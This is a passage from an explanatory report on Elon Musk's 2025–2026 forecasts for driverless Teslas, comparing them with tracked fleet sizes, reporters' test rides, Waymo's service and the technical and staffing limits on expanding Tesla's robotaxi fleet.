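Tesla has sued to overturn the finding, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February 2026 that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. It wants the Los Angeles County Superior Court to cancel an order that it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No ruling in the suit appears to have been reported by early December 2026, which leaves the DMV's finding in force.

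## Where did the target of a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2026 come from?

The figure comes from an interview Musk gave to the business channel CNBC on 20 May 2025. He said that by the end of 2026 Tesla would "probably have hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" cars driving themselves in the United States, so a million was the high end of a tentative estimate. Over the following year he set targets for how many people, cities and states Tesla would reach, and by the time he spoke in Tel Aviv he had stopped giving a nationwide number of cars.

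### The range Musk gave on CNBC

Musk meant cars that need no attention from anyone inside. The Daily Herald quoted him describing a ride as "Like you're asleep and you wake up at your destination." Without that condition, the forecast would be easy to meet, because Tesla had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers worldwide by April 2026, all of whom still had to watch the road. The newspaper's headline presented Musk's "probably" as a vow, though it used only the lower figure.

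The range also included more than robotaxis. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Brushes Off Potential Tesla-Uber Deal*, Musk told CNBC's David Faber that the autonomous fleet would combine Tesla's cars with customers' cars, which owners could add or withdraw as they liked. He compared this to a mix of Uber and Airbnb. Reaching hundreds of thousands of cars depended mostly on those customers, as did his 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis.

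Asia Business Daily's *Musk expresses confidence in robotaxi plans to CNBC* reports that Musk planned to start Tesla's own fleet with ten cars in the first week, then increase it to 20, 30 and 40, and to about 1,000 within a few months. San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Antonio would follow. Singh's *Musk Talks Robotaxi Details* adds that the pilot would at first be closed to the public and use only Tesla-owned cars.

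Musk was right about the first week, but a year later Tesla had only about 30 cars without safety monitors and no service in Los Angeles or San Antonio.

### "Millions" on the April 2025 earnings call

Four weeks before the CNBC interview, Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026 on Tesla's first-quarter call, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He did not limit that number to the United States, which may partly explain why it was larger than the one he gave CNBC.

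On the call, Musk explained more fully than in the interview why he expected so many self-driving Teslas. He argued that Tesla's software was a general solution that did not depend on detailed local maps, so once it worked in a few American cities it would work in all of them. Tesla could then send it in an update to cars already on the road, "the vast majority" of which he considered capable of being robotaxis. When his finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that the existing fleet could "hopefully" become autonomous this way, Musk corrected him: "With the software update, it will become autonomous."

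He expected growth to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. He said he could not predict how steep the middle would be, but he was sure the curve would end with most of Tesla's fleet driving itself.

Some of what Tesla's executives said on the same call should have made investors doubt this. Musk conceded that the cars might need separate settings for very snowy places, which weakens the claim that software proven in a few cities will work everywhere. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that test cars in Austin could go many days without an intervention that mattered, so his team could not easily tell whether a new version of the software was better or worse. Musk explained that if a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles, about a year of driving for one person, Tesla has to drive that far on average to see one.

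Testing therefore takes longer as the software improves, and the argument about updates doesn't account for this. An update can reach a million cars overnight, but Tesla first has to know that it is safe. The claim about "the vast majority" of cars was also hard to reconcile with Musk's admission three months earlier that Tesla would have to replace Hardware 3 computers.

Musk nonetheless told investors that owners would get unsupervised driving before the end of 2025. He said he was "confident" that they would be able to sleep through a ride in many US cities by then, a test he later repeated on CNBC. Tesla did not release unsupervised driving to any customer that year. Of Tesla's misses in 2025, this one mattered most for the million-car target, because Tesla could not count customers' cars until their owners no longer had to watch the road.

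### The targets in order

The table lists the main forecasts from January 2025 to April 2026. If a deadline had not yet passed on 18 May 2026, the day of the Tel Aviv interview, the last column describes the situation on that day.

| Date and venue | Forecast | Unit | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, earnings call | Paid robotaxi service in Austin, unsupervised | A launch | June 2025 | Opened on time with a monitor in every car; first public rides without one in January 2026 |
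| April 2025, earnings call | Owners can sleep in their cars in "many cities" | Cities | End of 2025 | No release to customers |
| April 2025, earnings call | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Cars | Second half of 2026 | About 30 by 18 May |
| May 2025, CNBC | About 1,000 robotaxis | Cars | "Within a few months" of launch | Missed |
| May 2025, CNBC | "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" | Cars | End of 2026 | About 30 by 18 May |
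| July 2025, earnings call | Autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population | People | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with an employee in the car on public rides |
| October 2025, earnings call | Service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | Metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Two |
| October 2025, podcast | 500 cars in Austin | Cars | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026, report to shareholders | Seven new cities | Cities | End of June 2026 | Two open by 18 May |
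| January 2026, Davos | "very, very widespread" in the US | None | End of 2026 | Three cities in Texas by 18 May |
| April 2026, earnings call | "a dozen or so states" | States | End of 2026 | One by 18 May |
| April 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | A release | "Probably" the fourth quarter of 2026 | None by 18 May |

In early 2025, Musk told investors on a call that things would "go ballistic next year" (Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). On the same call, he said Tesla would launch a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). In April, he told investors to expect 10 to 20 cars on "day one", according to Fortune.

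Electrek counts June 2025 among Musk's missed dates for unsupervised driving. That is fair, even though Tesla opened its ride service on time, because Musk had described the goal on the April call as paid rides "with no one in the car" apart from the customers.

The July 2025 target was conditional on regulators' approval, but Tesla fell far short of it. By December its service covered only parts of greater Austin and the Bay Area, which together have about 10 million residents, or roughly 3% of the US population. In October, with about two months left in the year, Musk had cut the target to between 8 and 10 metropolitan areas, but Tesla added none. The October targets reflect worse on his judgement than the July one, because a ten-week forecast ought to be much easier to get right than a five-month one.

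Tesla's list of seven new cities was a better target because anyone could check it. The cities were Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla had started service in only Dallas and Houston when Musk spoke in Tel Aviv, six weeks before the deadline.

### A million robotaxis in the 2025 pay award

Musk's pay package also includes a goal of "1 Million Robotaxis in Commercial Operation". Tesla's board granted him the share award on 3 September 2025, and shareholders approved it on 6 November with about 77% of the votes cast for or against. The goal is easy to confuse with the CNBC forecast, but it counts something different and has a different deadline.

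Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) defines a robotaxi for this purpose as a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transportation "without a human driver in the vehicle". Tesla, or someone acting on its behalf, must operate a daily average of at least a million of them in a transportation service over three consecutive months. Musk has until September 2035, ten years after the grant.

A privately owned Tesla that drives its sleeping owner to work would count towards the CNBC forecast, but not towards the pay goal unless the owner also put it into the ride service. The pay goal is worldwide, while Musk's CNBC forecast was for the United States. The pay goal's definition does not mention safety monitors, so the board could arguably count a car with an employee in the passenger seat, like those in Austin in 2025, because nobody is in the driver's seat. The agreement gives the board, or one of its committees,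 the final say on such questions.

Musk could collect most of the award without Tesla reaching a million robotaxis. Tesla divided the award into 12 blocks of about 35 million shares. He earns the first if Tesla reaches a value of $2 trillion and meets any one of 12 operational goals, such as delivering 20 million cars in total. Each further block requires a higher value and one more goal, so only the last block requires all 12. Musk could also earn blocks after September 2028 based on the company's value, even if Tesla hasn't met the required number of operational goals, if events outside its control, such as a law restricting robotaxis, seriously hurt its chances of meeting one of the newer product goals.

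The board's pay goal gave Musk almost nine more years to reach a million than his CNBC forecast in May had. This is at most weak evidence that Tesla's directors expected it to take longer than he had said. Boards don't usually choose pay goals as forecasts, and this one is stricter than his forecast about what counts toward the million.

### "Very, very widespread" at Davos

Musk used the word "widespread" four months before Tel Aviv, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 22 January 2026. Tesla began carrying the public in Austin without monitors the same day. According to the forum's transcript, Musk called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem" and said Tesla's robotaxi service would be "very, very widespread by the end of this year within the US".

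Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, was interviewing Musk and had asked about software updates. Fink did not ask what "widespread" meant, and Musk went straight on to the approval of supervised FSD in Europe.

He also said that Tesla had rolled out the service "in a few cities", which was an overstatement because it operated only in Austin and the Bay Area. A few days later, CleanTechnica (2026) judged the end-of-year target unlikely, noting that Tesla still used monitors and chase cars in Austin.

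"Solved" is also hard to reconcile with another statement Musk made in January, reported by Electrek, that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data before it could safely deploy unsupervised driving. Tesla had not yet collected that much. He may have meant that the method was settled and only the data was missing, but the data would still take months to gather.

At the end of the Davos interview, Musk said that for a happy life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". He was talking about life in general, but the remark is relevant to anyone relying on his dates.

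### What Musk told investors in April 2026

On the earnings call of 22 April 2026, less than four weeks before the Tel Aviv forecast, an investor asked about plans to expand beyond Austin. Alvarez (2026), in *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, quotes Musk as hoping to have unsupervised FSD or robotaxis operating in "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year, though Musk said "I don't know" before giving the number. Later in the call, he was a little firmer, saying "probably a dozen states or more".

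Musk was less sure about customers' cars. When an investor asked when those cars would get unsupervised driving, he answered, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter." A year earlier he had been "confident" of having it in many cities by the end of 2025.

He said Tesla could not safely release the software to everyone at once. A city might have a particularly complex intersection, or an unsafe one where people also tend to crash. Bad road markings and difficult weather were further problems. Tesla would therefore release the software gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe.

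Checking one area after another is sensible, but it undoes much of the argument for the million-car target, because Musk had reasoned in April 2025 that software that worked in a few American cities would work in all of them. Even if the first customers got the software on 1 October, Tesla would have three months to go from a few approved areas to hundreds of thousands of cars.

Musk also said that version 14.3 of the software was the last piece needed for unsupervised driving, but that it "wouldn't be right" to deploy on a very large scale before Tesla had finished and tested the major safety improvements it knew of. He expected version 15, a complete overhaul, "hopefully by the end of this year, but certainly by early next year".

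Musk did not say outright that large-scale deployment had to wait for version 15, and he noted that it depends on what "large scale" means. But if he meant version 15, then by his own account a very large fleet was more likely in 2027 than in 2026. This was the closest he came to withdrawing the CNBC forecast, and nobody on the call asked him about it.

In his opening remarks Musk named validation as the limit on expansion, but near the end of the call he said that much of what held back wider robotaxi deployment was convenience. The car "basically gets paranoid and gets stuck", he said. Some robotaxis hesitated to cross railway lines. Others waited at a traffic light that never changed, or kept circling a block because construction had closed the road they needed. He said a dozen or more once queued in a left-turn lane in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, when a human driver would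 have gone around it. Elluswamy said Tesla was also working to stop cars from dropping people off in slightly the wrong place.

Musk also said that Hardware 3 cars could not drive unsupervised because their computer has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4, so it moves data to and from memory far more slowly. Upgrading a car would require a new computer and new cameras. Service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would have to set up small factories in big cities to do the work. In the meantime, it planned to give these cars a reduced version of its newer supervised software.

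Musk had also pushed back his forecast of when autonomy would affect Tesla's financial results. In April 2025 he expected it to make a real difference around the middle or second half of 2026. A year later he said that revenue from unsupervised driving would probably not be "super material" in 2026, and would probably become significant in 2027.

Elluswamy said that Tesla's customers would pass 10 billion miles on FSD, the amount Musk had named in January, within the next few weeks. But Musk still put the release to customers at least five months away.

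### From a million cars to "widespread"

Over these 16 months, Musk stated his forecasts first in cars, then in people, then in metropolitan areas, and then with a word that gave no quantity. He departed from this order twice, returning to cars with the figure of 500 for Austin and giving investors a number of states after Davos. But he never again gave a nationwide number of cars, as he had on CNBC.

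Tesla appears much closer to its targets when they are counted in cities or states rather than cars, because a company can open a new state with a handful of cars. On 18 May 2026, Tesla had about 30 cars without monitors, which was 0.015% of the low end of the CNBC range if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000. It already had one of the roughly 12 states in the April target.

The change may have been innocent. Robotaxi companies do expand one city at a time, and Musk may simply have been answering the investor's question in April 2026, which was about new places. But the change replaced a target that Tesla was certain to miss by an enormous margin with others that it could plausibly meet.

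The Tel Aviv forecast is closest to the one from Davos, with the same deadline and key word. Musk dropped "very, very" and added "probably", so it was a weaker version of the Davos forecast, although much of the press reported it as news.

The Tel Aviv forecast is even weaker compared with the CNBC forecast, since 30 cars in each of a dozen states, 360 in total, might have been enough to meet the Tel Aviv one. But Musk did not withdraw the old forecast, so someone who remembered the million could have heard "widespread" as confirming it.

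By "widespread", Musk probably meant in many places rather than many cars, since he had so recently given the figure of a dozen states. A dozen states across several regions could reasonably be called widespread, and on that reading his Tel Aviv forecast is consistent with the one on the April 2026 call. If he meant many cars, the forecasts conflict, because he was promising for 2026 the kind of deployment he had just told investors it would be wrong to rush.

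Musk was bolder about the dozen states in Tel Aviv than he had been with investors. He had mostly presented them to investors as a hope, and in the interview he left out his earlier cautions about new software and stuck cars. He has not always been more cautious with investors, since he made his largest forecast, the "millions" of April 2025, on an earnings call. But the April 2026 call is a better guide than the interview to what he expected in May. He was hoping for small fleets in about a dozen states, with customers' cars to follow late in the year if testing went well.

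## How large and how usable was the service when he spoke?

Tesla had about 30 cars carrying riders without a safety monitor when Musk spoke on 18 May 2026. In the week to 26 May, people reported seeing only 20 of them in service: 14 in Austin, three in Dallas and three in Houston. Reporters who tried Tesla's robotaxis that spring often faced waits of more than 15 minutes, and sometimes could not get a car.

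### How Robotaxi Tracker counts the cars

Tesla did not publish the size of its driverless fleet, so most press figures came from the website Robotaxi Tracker. Landymore reports in *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort* that Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, created the site.

The site relies mainly on volunteers. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* explains that anyone who spots a robotaxi can submit its licence plate and a photo, which an administrator checks before adding the car. Riders can also log their trips, with a screenshot as evidence. The site records when people first and last saw each car, so it can count the cars seen in the past week, in the past month or ever.

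The site also estimates the number of working cars from waiting times. Its software checks the wait that Tesla quotes at fixed points around Austin and the Bay Area, then calculates the smallest number of cars that could explain those waits. For example, if Tesla quotes five minutes at two places half an hour apart, at least two cars must be working. As of April 2026, the site did not collect waiting times in Dallas or Houston.

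The site warns that it may "significantly undercount" a fleet, because it misses any car that nobody reports. The weekly figures for Dallas and Houston are especially uncertain, since one unreported car there changes the count by a quarter or more. A running total can also be too high, because it still includes cars that Tesla has withdrawn.

### Was the fleet shrinking?

Weekly counts suggest that the driverless fleet grew slightly between the end of April and late May, from about 17 cars to 20, although several outlets reported in late May that it was shrinking. Those reports compared counts over different periods. At the end of April, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* gave a total of 25 unsupervised cars ever seen, about 17 of them in the previous seven days. A month later, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not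 growing, new data shows* compared that total with a new weekly count of 20.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) found 39 unsupervised cars on the tracker on 13 May. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) treated that number as a peak from which the fleet had fallen to 20. But *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that the tracker still showed 39 on 29 May, so that figure almost certainly covers more than a week.

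Carscoops' *In 2020, Tesla Was Supposed To Have 1 Million Robotaxis* reported that the 30-day count in late May was 33. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made bold new bet that could lift TSLA stock* (2026) gave a similar figure, about 30, two days after the Tel Aviv interview.

Tesla's whole ride-hailing fleet, which includes Bay Area cars with an employee at the wheel, shrank by 44%, from 165 cars seen over 30 days in April to 92 over 30 days in May. Three quarters of that fall was in the Bay Area. Electrek's figures implied a 79% fall because they compared the 30-day count for April with the 34 cars seen over seven days in May.

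Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, had told investors in April that the robotaxi fleet grew during the first quarter, according to Alvarez. But the tracker's chart shows the total declining from about the start of the year. Both could be right if Taneja counted the cars Tesla had assigned to the service and the tracker counted those in use.

### Why Texas listed 42 cars and Austin about 50

The first official count came on 28 May, when Texas began requiring companies to hold a state authorization for commercial driverless trips. Tesla had registered 42 cars, according to The Star's *Tesla reveals its Texas robotaxi fleet is dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026), which described all of them as operating. However, a registered car may be in for repair or still waiting for its first passenger. Each company adds and deletes vehicles on its own list, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles'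 guide to the rules, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

The official figure still gives the tracker some support. If the state and the tracker listed mostly the same cars, the tracker's volunteers had found nearly all of them.

City officials put Tesla's fleet at about 50 cars in Austin alone, more than Tesla had registered in the whole state. The difference is probably cars with safety monitors. The tracker listed 48 Teslas carrying riders in Austin on 13 May, only 27 of them unsupervised, so the city seems to have counted both kinds. Tesla may have left cars with an employee at the wheel off its list because the state's requirement covers trips "without a human driver". The city also rounds its numbers, as in a 2025 slide that listed "~20" for Tesla and "100+" for Waymo.

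Tesla's registered fleet had grown to 59 by 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). The city's figure of about 50 appears in the Reuters investigation, which Malaysia's The Star published as *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026).

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Texas | Source |
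|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised cars ever seen | End of April | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 | Electrek |
| Unsupervised cars shown on the tracker | 13 May | 27 | 5 | 6 | 39 (the cities add up to 38) | CleanTechnica |
| Robotaxis, apparently with and without monitors | Reported 12 May | About 50 | No figure | No figure | No figure | The Star |
| Unsupervised cars seen in seven days | To 26 May | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 | Electrek |
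| Unsupervised cars seen in 30 days | To late May | No figure | No figure | No figure | 33 | Carscoops |
| Registered cars | 28 May | No figure | No figure | No figure | 42 | The Star |
| Registered cars | 9 June | No figure | No figure | No figure | 59 | Insurance Journal |

### The Reuters test rides

Reuters published its investigation on 12 May, six days before the Tel Aviv interview. Its reporters had tried the service in all three Texas cities.

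In Dallas, a reporter set out on a Monday afternoon from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, about five miles away. At 4:55 p.m. Tesla's app showed "high service demand", while Uber offered a car in eight minutes. The reporter searched for 36 minutes before a Tesla became available, with a 19-minute wait. The car avoided the expressway, drove for nearly 35 minutes on ordinary streets, and stopped at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. The whole journey, which usually takes about 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

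A support agent told him that the area around City Hall was "restricted", although it was inside Tesla's posted service map, and that the service was still in beta. When he tried two more places downtown, the app again showed drop-offs about 15 minutes' walk away. On a trip to a farmers' market, the car left him on the wrong side of a freeway. So the published map overstated where a rider could go.

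On another ride, the car missed the same left turn four times, circling the block after each attempt. It made the turn soon after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant.

The Houston reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she requested a second ride, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the booking. She searched for another 30 minutes, found nothing and took an Uber.

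These were a few trips in cities where Tesla had launched only weeks earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often the service failed. The evidence from Austin is much stronger because a reporter there checked the waiting time eight times a day for three weeks in April, or about 168 times if no checks were missed. No car was available in 27% of the checks. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half the time and was at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of checks. Reuters did not specify whether those shares include the checks that found no car. If they do, a rider had only about an even chance of getting a car within 15 minutes, and otherwise the chance was lower.

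The Austin checks covered Tesla robotaxis with and without monitors, so a rider who wanted a car without a monitor would have had fewer to choose from.

A Bloomberg reporter had similar trouble in Austin, according to an account Insurance Journal carried in June. The reporter waited up to 30 minutes for rides, and three of the ten rides had a monitor in the front seat. One car arrived but would not start the trip, and another dropped the reporter in an alley, where it blocked a truck. The article also quotes the Tesla investor Cathie Wood, who called a ride "remarkable", although the car got a $75 ticket.

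### Why few cars over a large area mean long waits

Suppose Tesla has 20 cars spread evenly over 80 square miles, and a car typically takes 10 minutes to reach a rider. Each car covers a square two miles on a side. If Tesla doubles the service area to 160 square miles without adding cars, each car covers a square about 2.8 miles on a side. It then has to drive about 41% farther to reach a rider, so the typical wait rises from 10 minutes to about 14.

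The longer pick-ups also reduce the number of rides the fleet can provide. If a trip takes 20 minutes, each car spent 30 minutes on a rider before the expansion and now spends 34. The 20 cars could serve 40 riders an hour before but only about 35 now, though more people live inside the boundary and may want a ride. When requests exceed that capacity, riders have to wait for a busy car or go without.

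Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told National Business Daily that a denser fleet shortens waits, turns more requests into rides and reduces the distance cars drive empty.

Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin for about 245 square miles, or roughly five square miles per car. Waymo had about 3,000 cars for 1,400 square miles across its 11 cities, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026). That is less than half a square mile per car. By the reasoning above, this tenfold difference means Tesla's pick-ups would be about three times as long.

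The few waiting times reporters have compared roughly fit this. The Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026), citing the Austin American-Statesman, put the average wait for a Waymo in the city at three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 at peak times. The Statesman's reporters waited 29 minutes for one Tesla and 13 for another.

Houston's service area was only about 25 square miles, but with three active cars, each had more than eight square miles to cover. If one was charging and another had a passenger, only the third was available, which may be why the Reuters reporter kept being offered the same car. If Tesla opened a whole state with three cars, few people could rely on getting a ride. Tesla made coverage harder in Austin in early June, when it let the cars without monitors serve the whole area instead of just part of South Austin.

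### Waymo in the same weeks

Waymo had 577 cars registered in Texas on 28 May, more than 13 times Tesla's total, and operated in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. In Austin it had more than 250 cars, five times as many as Tesla. Waymo had been carrying passengers there for about 18 months and Tesla for almost 11, so Waymo's head start explains only part of the difference. EVXL noted that Tesla also had far fewer registered cars than Avride, a smaller developer with 317, and was roughly level with Nuro (47) and Amazon's Zoox (35).

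By mid-June, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week nationwide with 3,500 cars in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Electrek was still using a figure of about 3,000 cars, which was probably out of date. Claims Journal reported that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because they might enter flooded roads, although a recall can include cars that are not in service.

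Those numbers work out at about 20 trips per car per day. If Tesla's 30 driverless cars had been equally busy, they would have made about 4,300 trips a week, less than 1% of Waymo's total. Electrek noted that Waymo had paused highway driving and some local services that month because of the flooding risk. Even so, Waymo's cars, unlike Tesla's, were already an ordinary way to get around several cities.

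### Why Tesla kept the fleet small

On the April earnings call, Musk attributed the limit on expansion to caution and the need for validation, saying, "We don't want to have a single accident or injury." He said there had been none so far, though Tesla had by then reported crashes in Austin to the federal safety regulator. MarketBeat reported that he also blamed cars getting stuck, which he called "convenience issues" rather than safety issues.

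The two explanations are compatible. In Reuters' account, the Dallas car that kept missing its turn did not endanger anyone, but the passenger needed help from a remote employee. Tesla can manage such incidents with 30 cars, but 3,000 cars failing equally often would cause a hundred times as many, and some would block traffic.

Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving at the University of South Carolina, saw the stuck cars as a sign that the technology was not ready. He told Bloomberg that Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, pointed to the consequences of a mistake. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its operating permit after one of its cars injured a pedestrian in 2023, and GM eventually closed the business.

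Regulation cannot explain the size of the Texas fleet, though Musk has also blamed regulators for the slow rollout. Until 28 May the state required little more than cameras, insurance and obedience to traffic laws. Tesla also did not need to wait for a special vehicle, because it was using the Model Y, which it builds in Austin. It could have put hundreds more on the road there and chose not to, which suggests that it did not yet trust the software at that scale. Musk had told investors that larger growth might have to wait for version 15 of the software.

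## What had to happen for driverless Teslas to spread beyond Texas?

Tesla had to make its software reliable enough to run many more cars without a human monitor. In each new city it also had to test the software, arrange charging and support, and satisfy state and local rules. It needed no new federal permission for the Model Y, and only the Cybercab raised a federal question, because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

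### How fast the fleet had to grow

When Musk spoke in Tel Aviv, 227 days were left in the year and about 30 driverless cars were in service. Reaching 1,000 cars by the end of the year would take just over five doublings, or one every 45 days. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Driverless cars on 31 December 2026 | Multiple of the May fleet | Time to double | Growth per week |
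|---|---|---|---|
| 360 (30 in each of a dozen states) | 12 | 63 days | 8% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 45 days | 11% |
| 3,000 (about Waymo's fleet in February) | 100 | 34 days | 15% |
| 200,000 (low end of the CNBC forecast) | 6,667 | 18 days | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 15 days | 38% |

The fleet's exact starting size matters little. Particle.news' *Musk Pledges ‘Widespread’ Tesla Robotaxis in the U.S. This Year* put the May fleet at 30 to 38 cars. Starting from 38, Tesla would have had 48 days for each doubling to reach 1,000 cars, and only about 15 days for each doubling to reach a million.

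On the July earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk said the service was growing by more than 10% a week, measured in miles driven. If the fleet grew by exactly 10% a week, 30 cars in mid-May would become about 660 by the end of the year, but mileage can also rise when the same cars spend longer on the road. An analyst pointed out that the fleet still seemed to number in the dozens. Elluswamy replied that Tesla tracks miles because its robotaxis run almost continuously, so a few cars can cover a lot of ground.

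Tesla could not have reached a million cars by building new ones. In the last 15 days of such a year, the fleet would have had to grow by 500,000 cars. Tesla's factories worldwide made 464,391 cars in the whole third quarter of 2026, Su Yang (2026) reported in Tencent News. Only a software update to cars that customers already owned could have added so many so quickly.

### What Tesla expected from version 15

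Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that Musk wanted to wait for version 15 before deploying a very large driverless fleet because he expected that version to take safety "to another level". A large fleet running the old version would have accidents that version 15 could have avoided.

A company could use this argument to wait forever, since a better version is always on the way. Waiting for version 15 made sense only if it was a much bigger improvement than usual and was coming soon, as Tesla said it was.

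Tesla could make smaller expansions without version 15. Elluswamy said in April that the cars in Texas ran variants of version 14.3, and that Tesla would keep adding cities with version 14 until version 15 arrived. By July the robotaxis had early builds of version 15. Tesla had divided the work on the new version into about seven projects, and Elluswamy said the early builds included 40% of them.

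One of the main changes is a new vision encoder, the software that interprets camera images of the road. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and uses it in customers' cars, robotaxis and its humanoid robot. When customers began receiving version 15 in November, Tesla said the encoder made critical interventions, in which a human has to step in, 25 times rarer, but it did not publish the underlying rate. Electrek estimated the new rate would be about one per 50,000 miles, which implies one per 2,000 miles before.

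If those figures are right, a rate of critical interventions that looks excellent to one owner can still be far too high for a large fleet. Suppose each robotaxi drives 150 miles a day. At one critical intervention per 2,000 miles, 30 cars would need about two a day, and 1,000 cars would need 75. At one per 50,000 miles, 1,000 cars would need three a day, but a million cars would need 3,000. Many of these situations would not end in a crash even if nobody intervened, and the robotaxis may do better than customers' cars because they stay in areas that Tesla has checked.

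### How Tesla checks a new city

Tesla's employees drive test cars across the United States. When an employee takes over from the software, Tesla simulates what would have happened otherwise. Elluswamy said in April that the company uses this analysis to decide whether to expand. Tesla also monitors customers' cars, which give it far more miles than its own testers can.

When asked whether Tesla looked at miles per intervention, per accident or per death, he said it tracked basically all of them. He gave no current values and no threshold that a city has to meet before Tesla removes its monitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Tesla applied the same standard in Houston as in Austin, or relaxed it to meet a date.

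The method also depends on how well the simulator predicts what other drivers would have done. Prediction is hardest in unusual situations, which matter most once the easy mistakes are gone.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of driving. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 50,000 miles takes about 150,000 miles without one. Thirty cars each driving 150 miles a day could do that in 33 days, but they would need about nine years to show that it happens less than once in 5 million miles. In April, an investor asked why Tesla did not put out thousands of cars with safety drivers to speed this up. Elluswamy said Tesla was enlarging its test fleet but did not explain why it wasn't adding thousands of cars.

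In July, an investor asked why Tesla was launching in new cities with a few cars each instead of concentrating its cars in one. Elluswamy said Tesla wanted to prove that its software worked in many places without much extra effort for each. He expected the time needed to launch in a city to "trend towards zero", until Tesla could launch in whole states at once.

Launching with a few cars in each city helps meet a forecast about where the cars will operate more than one about how many there will be. But three cars in a new city encounter few of its unusual junctions and badly marked roads in a month, so a launch without incidents is only weak evidence that 300 cars could drive safely there.

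### Safety as the limit on growth

Musk began the July call by explaining why the robotaxi service was not larger. He said most of the tens of thousands of American road deaths each year get no press, but "if we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news" and regulators would clamp down. Tesla was therefore expanding as fast as it could, he said, without harming people or, ideally, pets.

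Later in the call, Musk described the task as a "march of nines", from 99% reliability to 99.9%, 99.99% and so on. He said he thought this was the only thing really constraining growth. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. He named 99.999999% as the ideal but did not say whether he was counting miles, trips or decisions, so the figure cannot be used to test readiness.

The columnist Liam Denning, quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026), did not accept the explanation and wrote that Musk was trying to "finesse" investors' discomfort about the slow rollout.

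Musk's fear was reasonable, given what happened to Cruise, and safety was probably the main limit. But his account leaves out other problems that he and his colleagues described. In April he had said that cars getting stuck were by far the bigger issue. In July, minutes after he called reliability the only real constraint, Taneja said Tesla was also fixing operational problems while the fleet was small, and engineering chief Lars Moravy said it had to meet each city's requirements one at a time.

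A standard of no injuries would also rule out a large fleet. Americans suffer roughly one traffic injury for every 1.3 million miles of driving. A thousand robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover about 55 million miles a year. Even if they were ten times safer than human drivers, as Musk hoped, they would be involved in about four injuries a year. At some point Tesla would have to accept some injuries and persuade regulators to accept them too.

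### Staff, charging and stuck cars

A driverless car still needs people to look after it. Waymo told Senator Markey that it had about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. At that ratio, Tesla would need about 23 agents on duty for 1,000 cars and about 23,000 for a million. Covering one post around the clock takes a little over four full-time employees, so a million cars would require nearly 100,000 people. Tesla would need even more if its cars needed help more often than Waymo's.

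Those agents also need a connection to the car. Musk said in July that mobile coverage was poor or missing in many places, even in parts of Silicon Valley. He said Tesla was building Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, into the Cybercab so that cars would not go "missing in action". He had said in April that a Tesla doesn't need a mobile signal to drive safely, but the connection matters when a car has stopped and cannot continue without help.

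If remote staff cannot free a Model Y, someone can get in and drive it away. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a crew may have to tow it. Tesla needs fewer crews if fewer cars get stuck, which is one reason Musk's "convenience issues" could hold back expansion as much as safety did.

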